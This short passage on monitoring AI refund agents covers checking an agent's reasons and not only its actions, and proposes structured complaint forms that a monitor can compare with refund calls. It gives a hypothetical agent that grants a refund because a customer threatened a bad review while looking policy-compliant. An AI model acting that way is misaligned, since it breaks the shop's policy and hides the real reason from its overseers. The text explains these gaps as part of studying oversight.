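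The agent's reasons for a refund are harder to check than the amount. If the agent had refunded $40 for the lamp because the customer threatened to leave a bad review, it could have made the same calls as an agent that applied the policy correctly. Dantas and colleagues distinguish the safety of individual actions from the safety of the whole task, and report that no current system reliably connects the two at scale. There was a similar gap in quality on TravelPlanner, where every plan followed the flowchart but more than 90% failed.

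The shop can make the complaint easier to check by asking the customer to select the damaged item from a list. The monitor can then compare that selection with the item in the refund call. Someone would still need to look at a photograph to decide whether the lamp is broken.
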